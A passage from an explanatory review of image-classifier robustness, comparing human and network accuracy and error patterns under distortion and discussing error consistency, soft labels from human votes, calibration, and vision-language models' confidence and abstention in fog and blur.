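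| | Average person | Best person | Best model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

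The best person is ahead of the best model on Mosaic and level with it on Glitched. The best model is slightly ahead on Vertical Lines, but people beat every model at the strongest level of that distortion. On the other three distortions, the best model leads the best person by 18 to 41 points.

The comparison favours the models somewhat, because it sets the best of many models against the best of about six people, but a 41-point lead is far too large for this to explain. The best single model averaged 67.5% over all six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 19.9% for a ResNet-50. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 54.1% and 50.2%.

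Some of the models' lead probably comes from the background. The Stickers distortion hides 66% to 92% of the object, depending on its strength, and Li and colleagues think some models identify the picture from the background still visible around it. LAION-C has no pictures with misleading backgrounds, so these models may only be guessing the object that usually appears in such a setting.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 336,000 distorted photographs to check whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify them. Its accuracy on undistorted photographs hardly changed (99.8% before, 99.2% after). Its accuracy on Vertical Lines rose from 51% to 94%, while the best person scored 55%. Both people and the untuned models were therefore far less accurate than the information in the pictures allowed.

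The tuned model had practised on exactly these distortions, though, while the students had warmed up on different ones. It also probably used features that mean nothing to a person. (For Geometric Shapes and Stickers, the paper's separate breakdown by strength doesn't average to the figures in the table, so those two rows deserve less trust.)

### Why ImageNet-C became less useful

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C, the collection of corrupted photographs, by applying each corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs at five strengths. Ordinary ImageNet pictures contain hardly any of this damage, so a high score from a network trained only on them meant that it could handle new kinds of corruption.

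Training on web pictures removed the guarantee that the test corruptions were absent from a model's training data. When Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of the corruptions, they easily found pictures with similar blur, noise, weather and compression damage. On a standard measure of how much two sets of pictures differ in their features, the distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. A model trained on LAION may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar corruptions. ImageNet-C scores are also clustered near the top, at least when there are only 16 classes, which makes it harder to tell good models apart.

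Whether a model has trained on blurred pictures matters to someone who wants to know how it handles the unexpected, but much less to someone with a badly focused camera who just needs it to recognise what the pictures show. ImageNet-C is still a reasonable measure of how well a model recognises degraded pictures, whatever it was trained on.

### How a CLIP model can still score 26%

Some recent results look odd if web training makes ImageNet-C easy. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary CLIP model averages only 25.7% on ImageNet-C, while most of the models that Li and colleagues tested average around 60% or more. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the difference. It reports tests of a larger CLIP model and DINOv2, which learned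 from 142 million unlabelled pictures, on similar kinds of damage. All the figures in this table are percentages correct with 1,000 classes.

| | Sharp | Noise | Defocus blur | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP (Huang and colleagues) | 66.7 | 13.0 | 24.1 | 15.8 |
| Larger CLIP (Liu and colleagues) | 68.4 | 66.0 | 60.1 | 59.0 |
| DINOv2 with a trained last step (Liu and colleagues) | 86.6 | 85.7 | 82.2 | 82.9 |

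The two CLIP models are almost equally accurate on sharp pictures, but noise lowers the larger one's accuracy by 2 points and the smaller one's by 54. Both have the same number of classes, so that can't explain the difference. The larger model has 304 million weights, and the smaller one, apparently the standard version that Huang and colleagues use throughout, has 86 million. Size doesn't look like a good explanation either. Liu and colleagues measured how far degrading a picture moves a model's features, and the larger CLIP's features moved more than the smaller one's under every kind of degradation.

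Most of the difference between 26% and 60% or so for the two CLIP models is probably due to how badly the pictures were damaged. Liu and colleagues chose strengths typical of everyday photo editing. Their noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 26 on a scale from 0 to 255, while the weakest noise in the dog-breed experiment was 40 on the second scale. Huang and colleagues don't give the strength of the damage behind their ImageNet-C result, but such low scores suggest that it was high.

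The 26% differs from the LAION-C scores in two other ways. Huang and colleagues used CLIP without any training on ImageNet's labels, while nearly all the models in the LAION-C comparison were trained on them. The number of classes also differs. ImageNet has many separate classes for breeds and species, so naming the wrong breed of dog counts as an error with 1,000 classes but as correct with 16. The model in the fine-tuning experiment gets 88.6% of sharp pictures right with 1,000 classes and 99.8% with 16, although Li and colleagues also removed confusing photographs from the smaller set.

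Huang and colleagues didn't test any people, so the score of 26% doesn't show that people are still ahead. People find it hard to sort pictures into 1,000 classes even when the pictures are sharp. Dodge and Karam report that people in earlier ImageNet tests needed about a minute for each picture.

Training on web pictures doesn't make every model robust to strong corruption. The smaller CLIP learned from a huge number of them, presumably including many blurred ones, but still got three-quarters of the defocused photographs wrong.

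### Frontier models in 2026

*Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude-Opus-5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, on blurred greyscale photographs from model-vs-human. These models learn from pictures and text together and can discuss what a picture shows. The human answers came from four people.

Gemini's accuracy fell with blur much as people's did. When the blur matched eyesight of 20/165 (reading at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can read at 165), Gemini named 61% of the objects and people named 59%. For seven of the 14 models, the total loss of accuracy over all the blur levels was reliably between 0.8 and 1.25 times people's, which Chen counts as equivalent. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, the benchmark's viewing time, so the models again matched what people can recognize at a glance.

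People keep a clear lead on some pictures that require joining separate pieces into a whole. In *GestaltBench* (2026), a test made of such pictures, seven people each answered one of two 60-question forms. Three vision-language models also completed one of the forms, on which people averaged 67% and no model scored above 30%. Many questions had no list of answers, so ruling out wrong ones helped less than in a 16-way choice.

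The human lead varied a lot between the test's 12 kinds of picture. People scored 89% and the best model 18% on one kind, but on another people scored 71% and the best model 88%. But the overall result resembles the pattern in LAION-C, where people did best against the models on Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched. Those distortions break up or replace local detail across the whole picture, so an observer has to rely on the overall arrangement.

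## Which mistakes people and networks make

Two observers can be equally accurate and still get different pictures wrong. Suppose a person and a network each identify the animal in 80 of 100 blurred pictures. If they fail on the same 20, those pictures are probably just hard. If the network fails on 20 that the person found easy, the two are probably using different information.

How often people and networks agree doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes, because two accurate observers agree on most pictures by both being right. Geirhos and colleagues point out in describing their model-vs-human benchmark that two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of the pictures, even if they never get the same one wrong.

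### Measuring shared mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency, which shows how far agreement exceeds chance. It uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. The formula is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists and doctors use to compare people who rate the same things:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}},\qquad p_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

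Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated, which depends only on their accuracies, $p_1$ and $p_2$. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means that they agree as often as chance predicts.

If two observers each get 80 out of 100 pictures right, by chance they will both be right on 64 and both be wrong on 4, on average, so they should agree on 68. The table compares one person with a second person and with a network, using invented counts that give results close to real ones.

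| Compared with | Both right | Both wrong | Only first person right | Only the other right | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person | 71 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Network | 68 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 0.25 |

The network's answers match the person's on 76 of the 100 pictures, 8 more than chance predicts. Perfect agreement would be 32 more than chance, so κ is 8/32, or 0.25. The second person's answers match the first person's on 82 pictures, only 6 more than the network's do, but κ is much higher.

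Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when a person and a network are equally accurate, κ can be read as the share of pictures on which the network copies the person's success or failure. If both are right on 80% of the pictures, a κ of 0.25 is what you would get if the network copied the person on a quarter of them and was right on a random 80% of the rest.

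The maximum κ is lower when the network and the person differ in accuracy. Suppose the person gets 80 of the 100 pictures right and the network gets 95 right. Even if the person was also wrong on all five pictures the network missed, κ is only 0.35. A network that is always right has a κ of 0 with any person who makes mistakes. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend using pictures that people get right about half the time, because κ then equals the share of pictures on which the network copies the person's result, whatever the network's accuracy.

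The measure is also noisy. In simulations, a test with 400 pictures gave a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide, which is roughly the size of the difference between people and networks on the model-vs-human benchmark. The same study reanalysed the benchmark's data and found that many of the differences between networks could have been due to chance. The difference between people and networks is probably real.

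In the 2020 experiments, κ on the hybrids of shape and texture (such as the cat with an elephant's skin) averaged 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network with internal loops inspired by the brain, also scored 0.07 with people but 0.71 with ResNet-50, so the two networks made largely the same mistakes despite their quite different designs.

Unequal accuracy must explain part of the difference between networks and people. An answer to one of these hybrids counts as right if it matches the shape, and people usually chose the shape while ResNet-50 seldom did. But κ between people and networks was also close to zero for line drawings, which have little texture to mislead a network. Training on much larger collections later brought networks closer to people on some kinds of picture, but not all.

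### When cats become dogs but dogs don't become cats

Error consistency does not measure which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person labels a blurred cat "dog" and a network labels it "truck", the picture counts as agreement because both are wrong. To see the difference you need a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class gets each answer.

Suppose a person and a network each see 100 blurred cats and 100 blurred dogs. The person labels 25 of the cats "dog" and 22 of the dogs "cat". The network labels 45 of the cats "dog" but only 2 of the dogs "cat". Both make 47 mistakes, so their accuracy is the same, but almost all of the network's mistakes are cats labeled "dog".

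Most of the network's mistakes are cats labelled as dogs, so its "cat" answers are more reliable than its "dog" answers. It is right 96% of the time when it answers "cat" (55 out of 57) and 69% of the time when it answers "dog" (98 out of 143). The person's two answers are about equally reliable, at 77% and 76%.

*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) looks for this pattern in about 83,000 human answers to photographs with 12 kinds of distortion. It compares them with the answers of three standard convolutional networks (GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-19) and many ResNet-50s trained on distorted pictures. For each of the 120 pairs among the 16 classes, it takes the difference between how often the first class is mistaken for the second and how often the second is mistaken for the first. In the example above,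 that difference is 0.03 for the person and 0.43 for the network.

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with any difference between directions | 0.712 | 0.535 |
| Average difference in those pairs | 0.042 | 0.141 |

People slightly favored one class over the other in many pairs of classes, while networks strongly favored one class in fewer pairs. Accuracy doesn't explain this difference for the three standard networks. They got 50% to 52% of the pictures right and people got 56%, a gap too small to be statistically reliable.

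The paper's confusion maps show that ResNet-152's wrong answers tended to fall into a few classes, which depended on the distortion. These were "dog" under a distortion that makes objects look as if they are at the edge of vision, "dog" and "keyboard" under noise, and "bottle", "chair" and "clock" when only fine detail was left. In the 2017 experiment, AlexNet labelled 92% of very noisy pictures "bottle", which looks like an extreme case of the same pattern.

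"Dog" was therefore partly a default answer for damaged pictures, not just the result of confusing similar animals. Lost detail can explain why a cat is mistaken for a dog, but not why so many wrong answers are "keyboard", since a keyboard has little in common with any animal.

The class that a network wrongly favours changes with the distortion. Its developers therefore couldn't correct the bias by always subtracting the same constant from the score for one class, such as "dog". Caglar and colleagues scored how consistently the same class received the most wrong answers, with 1 meaning always. People scored 0.73 and networks between 0.21 and 0.46.

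The finding about the size of the differences is more secure than the one about the number of pairs. A pair counts if its two rates differ at all, so the number of such pairs grows with the length of the experiment. The human figure of 0.712 comes from several people's pooled answers, and it fell to about 0.33 when Caglar and colleagues reduced those answers to the number one person gave. The average difference was between 0.024 and 0.043 for every individual they checked, compared with at least 0.121 for the three standard networks.

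Networks trained on a single distortion or on mixtures of noise had even smaller average differences than people, at 0.030 and 0.025. They still had fewer uneven pairs, but they got about 78% of the pictures right, and a network that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to produce such pairs.

The collapse persists in newer designs. Caglar and colleagues tested 15 more recent networks, including vision transformers and CLIP, and pooled the answers over all strengths of each distortion. The average difference was 0.022 for people and between 0.050 and 0.090 for the families of network. CLIP and five others that rank among the most human-like on error consistency were also clearly more lopsided than people overall, so a network can fail on much the same pictures as people and still give different wrong answers.

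### Generative classifiers and a simpler explanation

Most classifiers compute a score for each class directly from the picture. A generative classifier instead uses a model that can make pictures to estimate how probable the given picture $x$ is under each class, such as $P(x\mid\text{cat})$ and $P(x\mid\text{dog})$. Assuming that the classes are equally common, it picks the one that gives the picture the highest probability. Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the nineteenth century that human vision also works by inferring the likely causes of what reaches the eye. If generative classifiers made the same kinds of mistakes as people, that would be some support for his idea.

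*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested this with three programs that make pictures from text. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a photograph, the experimenters add random noise to it and have the model restore it once for each class, with prompts such as "A bad photo of a cat" and "A bad photo of a dog". They then choose the class whose restored pictures are closest to the original on average, across many amounts of noise. The third program, Parti, computes the probability of the picture more directly.

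Imagen reached an error consistency of 0.31 with people on the model-vs-human benchmark, the highest so far. It also chose shape over texture 99% of the time. Jaini and colleagues suggested that training on noisy pictures might make such models rely more on coarse detail. They acknowledged that the three programs they tested received pictures of different sizes.

Wolff and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation for why Imagen's mistakes resemble people's, based on picture size. Imagen's first stage handles pictures only 64 pixels wide, so the experimenters had shrunk the benchmark's photographs to fit. Shrinking a picture removes fine detail, so it acts as a low-pass filter. Wolff and colleagues then measured whether shrinking or blurring pictures also made mistakes more like people's in the large CLIP model from their blurring experiment, which isn't generative.

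| | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parti, 256 pixels wide | 0.23 | 58% |
| Stable Diffusion, 512 pixels wide | 0.26 | 69% |
| Imagen, 64 pixels wide | 0.31 | 71% |
| CLIP, ordinary pictures | 0.28 | 78% |
| CLIP, shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred with σ = 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 72% |
| People with one another | 0.43 | 72% |

Shrinking the pictures was enough to make CLIP's mistakes match people's more closely than Imagen's did, and blurring them removed more than half of the gap between CLIP and people. A model therefore doesn't have to be generative to fail on the same pictures as people. The results for Stable Diffusion and Parti also support this, since both are generative but received larger pictures and did no better than CLIP.

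This doesn't prove that small pictures caused Imagen's score, because Wolff and colleagues didn't run Imagen on sharper ones. Being generative might still have helped, but probably not much. Imagen scored only 0.03 higher than ordinary CLIP, which is a small difference for such a noisy measure, and shrinking the pictures was enough to raise CLIP's score by 0.07.

Blur probably helps because people don't receive all the fine detail in a picture. The lens of the eye blurs the picture slightly, and early processing in the visual system loses more detail, especially when the picture appears for only 200 milliseconds, as it does in this benchmark. Wolff and colleagues used published measurements of how well people see stripes of different widths to calculate that a Gaussian blur of about 2.5 pixels comes closest to this loss. The same strength had worked best with CLIP. Filtering the pictures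 with the human measurements instead of a Gaussian blur gave almost the same error consistency, 0.365.

The best amount of blur should therefore depend on how large the picture appears and how long people see it. When people look for longer, they can use more fine detail and move their eyes. Wolff and colleagues didn't test whether blurring still helps in that case.

### More human mistakes, fewer right answers

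Blurring lowered CLIP's accuracy by 6 points, to the human average. This may explain some of the gain in κ, because unequal accuracies hold κ down. But losing accuracy isn't enough by itself to raise κ. When Wolff and colleagues removed coarse detail instead of fine detail, accuracy dropped sharply and κ was low.

They also calculated the best possible combinations of accuracy and error consistency on this benchmark. The highest average κ that any set of answers could reach with these people is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, κ must approach zero, because a network that makes no mistakes can't share any with people.

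The maximum possible agreement between a network and people is higher than the 0.43 between people, because everyone makes some mistakes that nobody else makes. A network that failed only where most people fail would avoid those mistakes, so it would agree with each person more than people agree with one another. CLIP with blur, at 0.37 and 72%, is still far from this maximum.

Leaving out the blur is better when the only goal is to identify the animal correctly. But human-like mistakes are useful for studying human vision, and they may have practical value too. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that people find a machine's failures easier to predict and accept when those failures resemble human ones. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

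### Mild and severe distortion

An average over a whole benchmark can hide a difference between results on slightly and badly damaged pictures. Different distortions are also hard to compare, because blur is measured in pixels and noise in brightness. Xu and colleagues put the distortions in the model-vs-human benchmark on one scale, according to how much each lowers human accuracy.

The score for an accuracy $a$ is the number of standard deviations its log-odds, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, lie above or below the average for undistorted pictures. For undistorted pictures, the log-odds average 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If a distortion lowers people's accuracy to 70%, the log-odds are 0.85 and the score is (0.85 − 2.14)/0.28, or about −4.6.

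The scores fell into four groups: little or no loss, mild loss, severe loss, and loss so extreme that people were only guessing. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of their comparison with networks because agreement between people who are guessing is meaningless. People's confusions were more alike for distortions of similar difficulty than for different strengths of the same distortion, which suggests that the scale captures something real about human vision.

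Researchers compared 31 networks with people using two measures, error consistency and misclassification agreement. Misclassification agreement is how often two observers give the same wrong answer to pictures they both get wrong, corrected for chance. The researchers averaged the two measures and divided the result by the agreement between people.

Convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were under mild distortion, but vision transformers were closer under severe distortion. (The paper's introduction states the reverse, but its statistical tests, abstract and discussion support this order.) Vision-language models such as CLIP ranked high in both groups. No network agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

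The vision-language models were trained on far more pictures than the other models, so their advantage may have little to do with language. The comparison between convolutional networks and transformers is fairer because nearly all of those models were trained on the same ImageNet photographs.

Blur is an exception to the ranking. Transformers were closer to people than convolutional networks were, even under mild blur. Under severe blur, convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero, as it did under severe noise, while vision-language models had exceptionally high error consistency with people.

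A mildly distorted picture often gives several people the same wrong idea, which Xu and colleagues call a "false lead". Under severe distortion, wrong answers usually vary more from person to person. With severe blur, however, people still agreed fairly well on the wrong answer, and networks agreed with them much less. Of the three distortions that Xu and colleagues examined most closely (blur, low contrast and the removal of coarse detail), blur produced the largest gap between people's agreement with each other and networks' agreement with people.

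## Confidence and doubt: does a classifier know when a picture is unclear?

Careful people tend to disagree about an unclear picture, so counting many people's answers is a reasonable way to measure how unclear it is. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) did this in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, each only 32 pixels wide. They paid 2,571 people online to sort 200 pictures each into the ten classes. An obvious picture came up every 20 trials to check attention, and they discarded the answers of 14 people who got too many of these wrong. That left 511,400 answers, or about 51 per picture. The collection, CIFAR-10H, supplied the votes in the earlier attempts to estimate irreducible error.

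Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, turned the votes into a score for each picture:

$$u = 1 - (\text{share of votes for the original label}) + (\text{largest share for any other class}).$$

If a picture labelled cat gets 30 votes for cat and 20 for dog, the score is 1 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8. It would be 0 if everyone chose cat, and above 1 if dog got more votes than cat.

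Even at this tiny size, people largely agree on most of the pictures. More than 80% of the pictures score below 0.1, which means that over 90% of people chose the original label for each one. Only about 2%, or 200 pictures, score above 0.7, the score for a 65/35 split between two classes. The paper also mentions about 400 pictures above 1.2, but both figures can't be right.

These figures cover all ten classes. In the 2017 experiment with larger photographs, people who saw each one for a fifth of a second called 11.7% of the cats dogs, which gives a rough figure for cats alone. That rate could come from a small chance of error on every cat or from a few cats that nearly everyone gets wrong, and it takes repeated votes on the same picture to find out which. In CIFAR-10H as a whole, about 30% of the pictures account for most of the disagreement.

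### Training on the votes

Peterson and colleagues then used the votes as soft labels, so a picture with 30 votes for cat and 20 for dog had a target of 60% cat and 40% dog. They trained eight convolutional network designs on these targets and, for comparison, on the usual single labels. Each network learned from 9,000 pictures.

They tested the networks on CIFAR-10's other 50,000 pictures and on several less familiar sets. The least familiar, ImageNet-Far, contains shrunken photographs of things related to CIFAR-10's categories, with a zebra counted as a horse and a gazelle as a deer. The loss in this table is the cross-entropy loss from the first section, averaged over the test pictures.

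| | Single labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, loss | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far, accuracy | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| ImageNet-Far, loss | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Every design became slightly more accurate on every test set, but the loss changed much more. A loss of 2.9 means the network gave the correct class a probability of about 6%, and a loss of 1.8 means about 17%. Networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. This matches the theory's prediction if single labels mainly damage a network's confidence rather than its accuracy.

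The benefit might have come from any softening of the labels, whether or not it reflected what people see. To check, the experimenters fine-tuned networks already trained on the 50,000 ordinary pictures, using different kinds of labels, and measured the loss against human votes on pictures held back from training. For VGG, one of the eight designs, the loss was 0.54 after fine-tuning on single labels and 0.47 with mixup, a method that blends pairs of pictures and their labels. It was 0.42 when all pictures in a category, such as cats, shared the same average soft label, and 0.34 when each picture's label came from its own votes. Drawing one of those votes at random each time the picture came up worked about as well, with a loss of 0.35. Labels that reflect how people confuse whole categories therefore help, and labels that reflect how people voted on each picture help more.

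Peterson and colleagues also concluded that soft labels protect networks from adversarial attacks, but the evidence is weak. Their simpler attack takes a single step and changes each pixel value by at most 4, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Under this attack, soft labels improved accuracy in five of the eight network designs, made no difference in one and reduced it in two. A stronger attack, which repeats the step many times, reduced accuracy to 1% for the soft-label networks and 0% for the others. The soft-label networks' loss rose more slowly during this attack, so they were less confident in their wrong answers.

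### Calibration error

A classifier is well calibrated if, among all the pictures it labels with 70% confidence, about 70% of the labels are right. Confidence here means the probability of the top answer. Expected calibration error measures how far a classifier is from this. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

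$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures and its answers fall into two bins.

| Confidence | Pictures | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 60 | 95% | 54 | 90% | 0.05 |
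| Under 80% | 40 | 70% | 20 | 50% | 0.20 |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. Most of it comes from the less confident answers, which were right only half the time. Researchers commonly use ten bins or more, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same wide bin can cancel out.

One common way to correct a classifier's confidence is to divide all the scores by a constant before applying softmax. Dividing the scores of 2.0, 1.6 and −1.0 from the first section by 2 lowers the probability of cat from 58% to 49%, but the answer is still cat. Developers choose the constant by testing the classifier on pictures kept out of training. If those pictures are sharp, the constant will probably be too small for blurred pictures, where accuracy is lower.

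### Confidence in fog

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, measured how models' confidence changes as fog obscures a picture. They added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs, based on the estimated distance to each part of the scene, and reduced the visibility in steps from 250 metres to about 2. At each step they asked five small open vision-language models to name the object inside a red box from four options. They recorded the probability each model gave its answer and asked it to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100.

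One of them, Qwen3-VL-2B, got 99% of clear pictures right, 74% at a visibility of 15.6 metres and 38% at 7.8 metres. At 2 metres it got 25%, the score expected from guessing. Its average stated confidence at 2 metres was 90%, and the average probability it assigned to its answers was 81%. Both figures were almost the same for a plain grey rectangle with a red box on it. For the four models that were confident on clear pictures, the calibration error in the thickest fog was about 0.5.

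When Qwen3-VL-2B was asked to give a low number if the image was too unclear, its stated confidence for images in the thickest fog rose to 96%.

Two models were partial exceptions. SmolVLM2's answer probabilities fell along with its accuracy, but they were too low even in light fog, where it got 86% right with an average probability of 70%. The largest model, Qwen3-VL-4B, lowered its stated confidence to 61%, though its answer probabilities stayed at 84%.

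The probabilities were still useful in lighter fog. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For Qwen3-VL-2B it was 0.98 at 62.5 metres and 0.89 at 15.6 metres, but only 0.53 at 2 metres, where useful confidence scores mattered most.

Tests on ImageNet-C would not have revealed any of this. Fauzan and Surya calculated that its five fog strengths correspond to visibilities from about 110 down to 55 metres, and accuracy at those strengths stayed within 5 points of its value on clear pictures.

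Darkness has a similar effect to fog. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found that severe underexposure lowered one small model's accuracy from 99% to 22% and another's from 97% to 42%, while their confidence barely changed. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four vision-language models on blurred pictures paired with misleading documents. Accuracy fell from over 92% to between 41% and 60%, with calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.30. For every model, blur and misleading documents together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

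### Very sure, very far away

Nothing in an ordinary network's arithmetic requires its confidence to drop when an input looks unlike anything in the training data.

Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network made of weighted sums and ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into regions. Within one region, each class score is simply a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Now take an input $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$. Eventually the input enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on the score for class $c$ is

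$$s_c(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(w_c\cdot x)+b_c,$$

where $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and constant for that class in that region. The difference between two classes' scores therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$. If it grows by 0.4 for each unit of $\alpha$, and the constants are equal, the odds are about 55 to 1 when $\alpha$ is 10 and about 22,000 to 1 when $\alpha$ is 25. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, confidence approaches 100% in this way from almost any starting input.

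Pixels have a maximum brightness, so no real photograph can be arbitrarily far from the training data. Still, the proof means we can't assume that a network given nonsense will fall back to something like 33% each for cat, dog and truck. A network has that fallback only if training or design adds it.

### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to measure how familiar a picture is, which softmax does not do. It gives each picture a familiarity score and rejects those that score below a threshold.

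The simplest confidence score is the probability a classifier gives its top class. Fauzan and Surya note in their review of earlier work that this score is a strong baseline for catching ordinary errors. But it can't be used to reject the toaster from the first section without also rejecting the real cat, because both got 58% for cat.

Another method uses the class scores before softmax discards their overall level. It adds up the exponentials of the scores and takes the logarithm of the total. The result is ln(12.71), or about 2.5, for the animal and about −2.5 for the toaster, whose scores were each 5 lower. A threshold of 0 would therefore accept the animal and reject the toaster. A third method ignores the class scores and compares the picture's features, such as the 512 numbers in ResNet-18, with those of the training pictures. If its features are far from those of every training picture,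 the picture is probably unfamiliar.

For a network trained on cats and dogs, a toaster is easy to detect as unfamiliar because it has little in common with either animal. A fox is harder because it has fur, pointed ears and four legs, so the network may produce high scores for it and features similar to those of cats and dogs. Benchmarks usually test near cases like the fox separately from far ones like the toaster, and detectors tend to do much better on the far ones.

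Blur causes the opposite problem. It weakens the features that a cat normally produces, so a detector may reject a blurred cat that the classifier labels correctly. That is a mistake if the detector is meant to find new species, but it may be useful for keeping bad photographs out of a medical system.

### When to give no answer

A classifier with a confidence threshold gives its top answer if its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. Its coverage is the share of pictures it answers, and its error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the calibration example, the classifier makes 26 errors when it answers all 100 pictures. With a threshold of 80%, coverage falls to 60% and the error rate falls to 10%, because 20 of the 26 errors were among the 40 less confident answers.

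The right confidence threshold depends on how bad a wrong label is compared with having a person check the picture. If a wrong label is five times as bad, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below a fifth. Setting the threshold this way requires calibrated confidence. Without it, a developer can still find a good threshold by trial, as long as wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B's wrong answers did not tend to have lower confidence, so no threshold would have worked.

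A classifier can also answer with a broader category, as some wildlife-camera systems do. If the probabilities are 58% for cat, 39% for dog and 3% for truck, and the threshold is 90%, "cat" falls below the threshold. But cat and dog together make 97%, so the classifier can answer "animal". This works well for blurred pictures, because lost detail mostly causes confusion between similar classes. It doesn't help with the toaster, which the classifier would also label "animal" with 97% confidence.

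Human votes give an idea of how much a classifier could gain by abstaining on ambiguous pictures. Zhang and Evans tested a network trained to resist adversarial attacks. When they left out the 2% of CIFAR-10 test pictures on which people disagreed most, its accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3%. These figures imply that it got about 80 of those 200 pictures wrong, an error rate of 40% compared with 10% overall. It also got over 900 of the other pictures wrong, so ambiguity to people explains only a small part of its errors. A classifier couldn't use this rule in practice, because new pictures don't come with 51 human votes each.

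Vision-language models can abstain in words if the question allows it. In the fog experiment, Fauzan and Surya repeated the questions with a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". At a visibility of 7.8 metres, the four models that had reported high confidence chose this option 85% to 97% of the time, so they could usually pick out the unreadable pictures.

The wording of the option mattered, though. Qwen3-VL-2B chose it only 53% of the time when it read "I don't know". SmolVLM2 chose the longer wording on 96% of clear pictures, so its abstentions are useless as a sign that a picture is unclear. The format of the question mattered even more. When asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the object was a bus, the four confident models chose the longer wording at most 10% of the time at 7.8 metres. As the fog thickened, they answered "no" to nearly everything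 instead.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) also found that models can encode whether a question is answerable without using that information in their answers. The benchmark contains 1,404 pairs of videos of physical events, in which one change makes the outcome impossible to determine from the second video. To score well, a model must answer correctly on the first video and abstain on the second. The best of 16 vision-language models scored 0.292. Yet a linear classifier using a model's internal activations could separate answerable from unanswerable videos with an AUROC of up to 0.91. Shifting the activations in a single layer along one direction made a model abstain more or less often, so the information can affect the answer.

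*HumblePRM* (2026) rewards a model separately for describing a picture accurately and for judging whether that description is enough to answer the question. The model became considerably better at declining to answer when pictures were ambiguous. On clear pictures, it was about as accurate as with ordinary training, which rewards only the final answer.

### Answers that survive the blur

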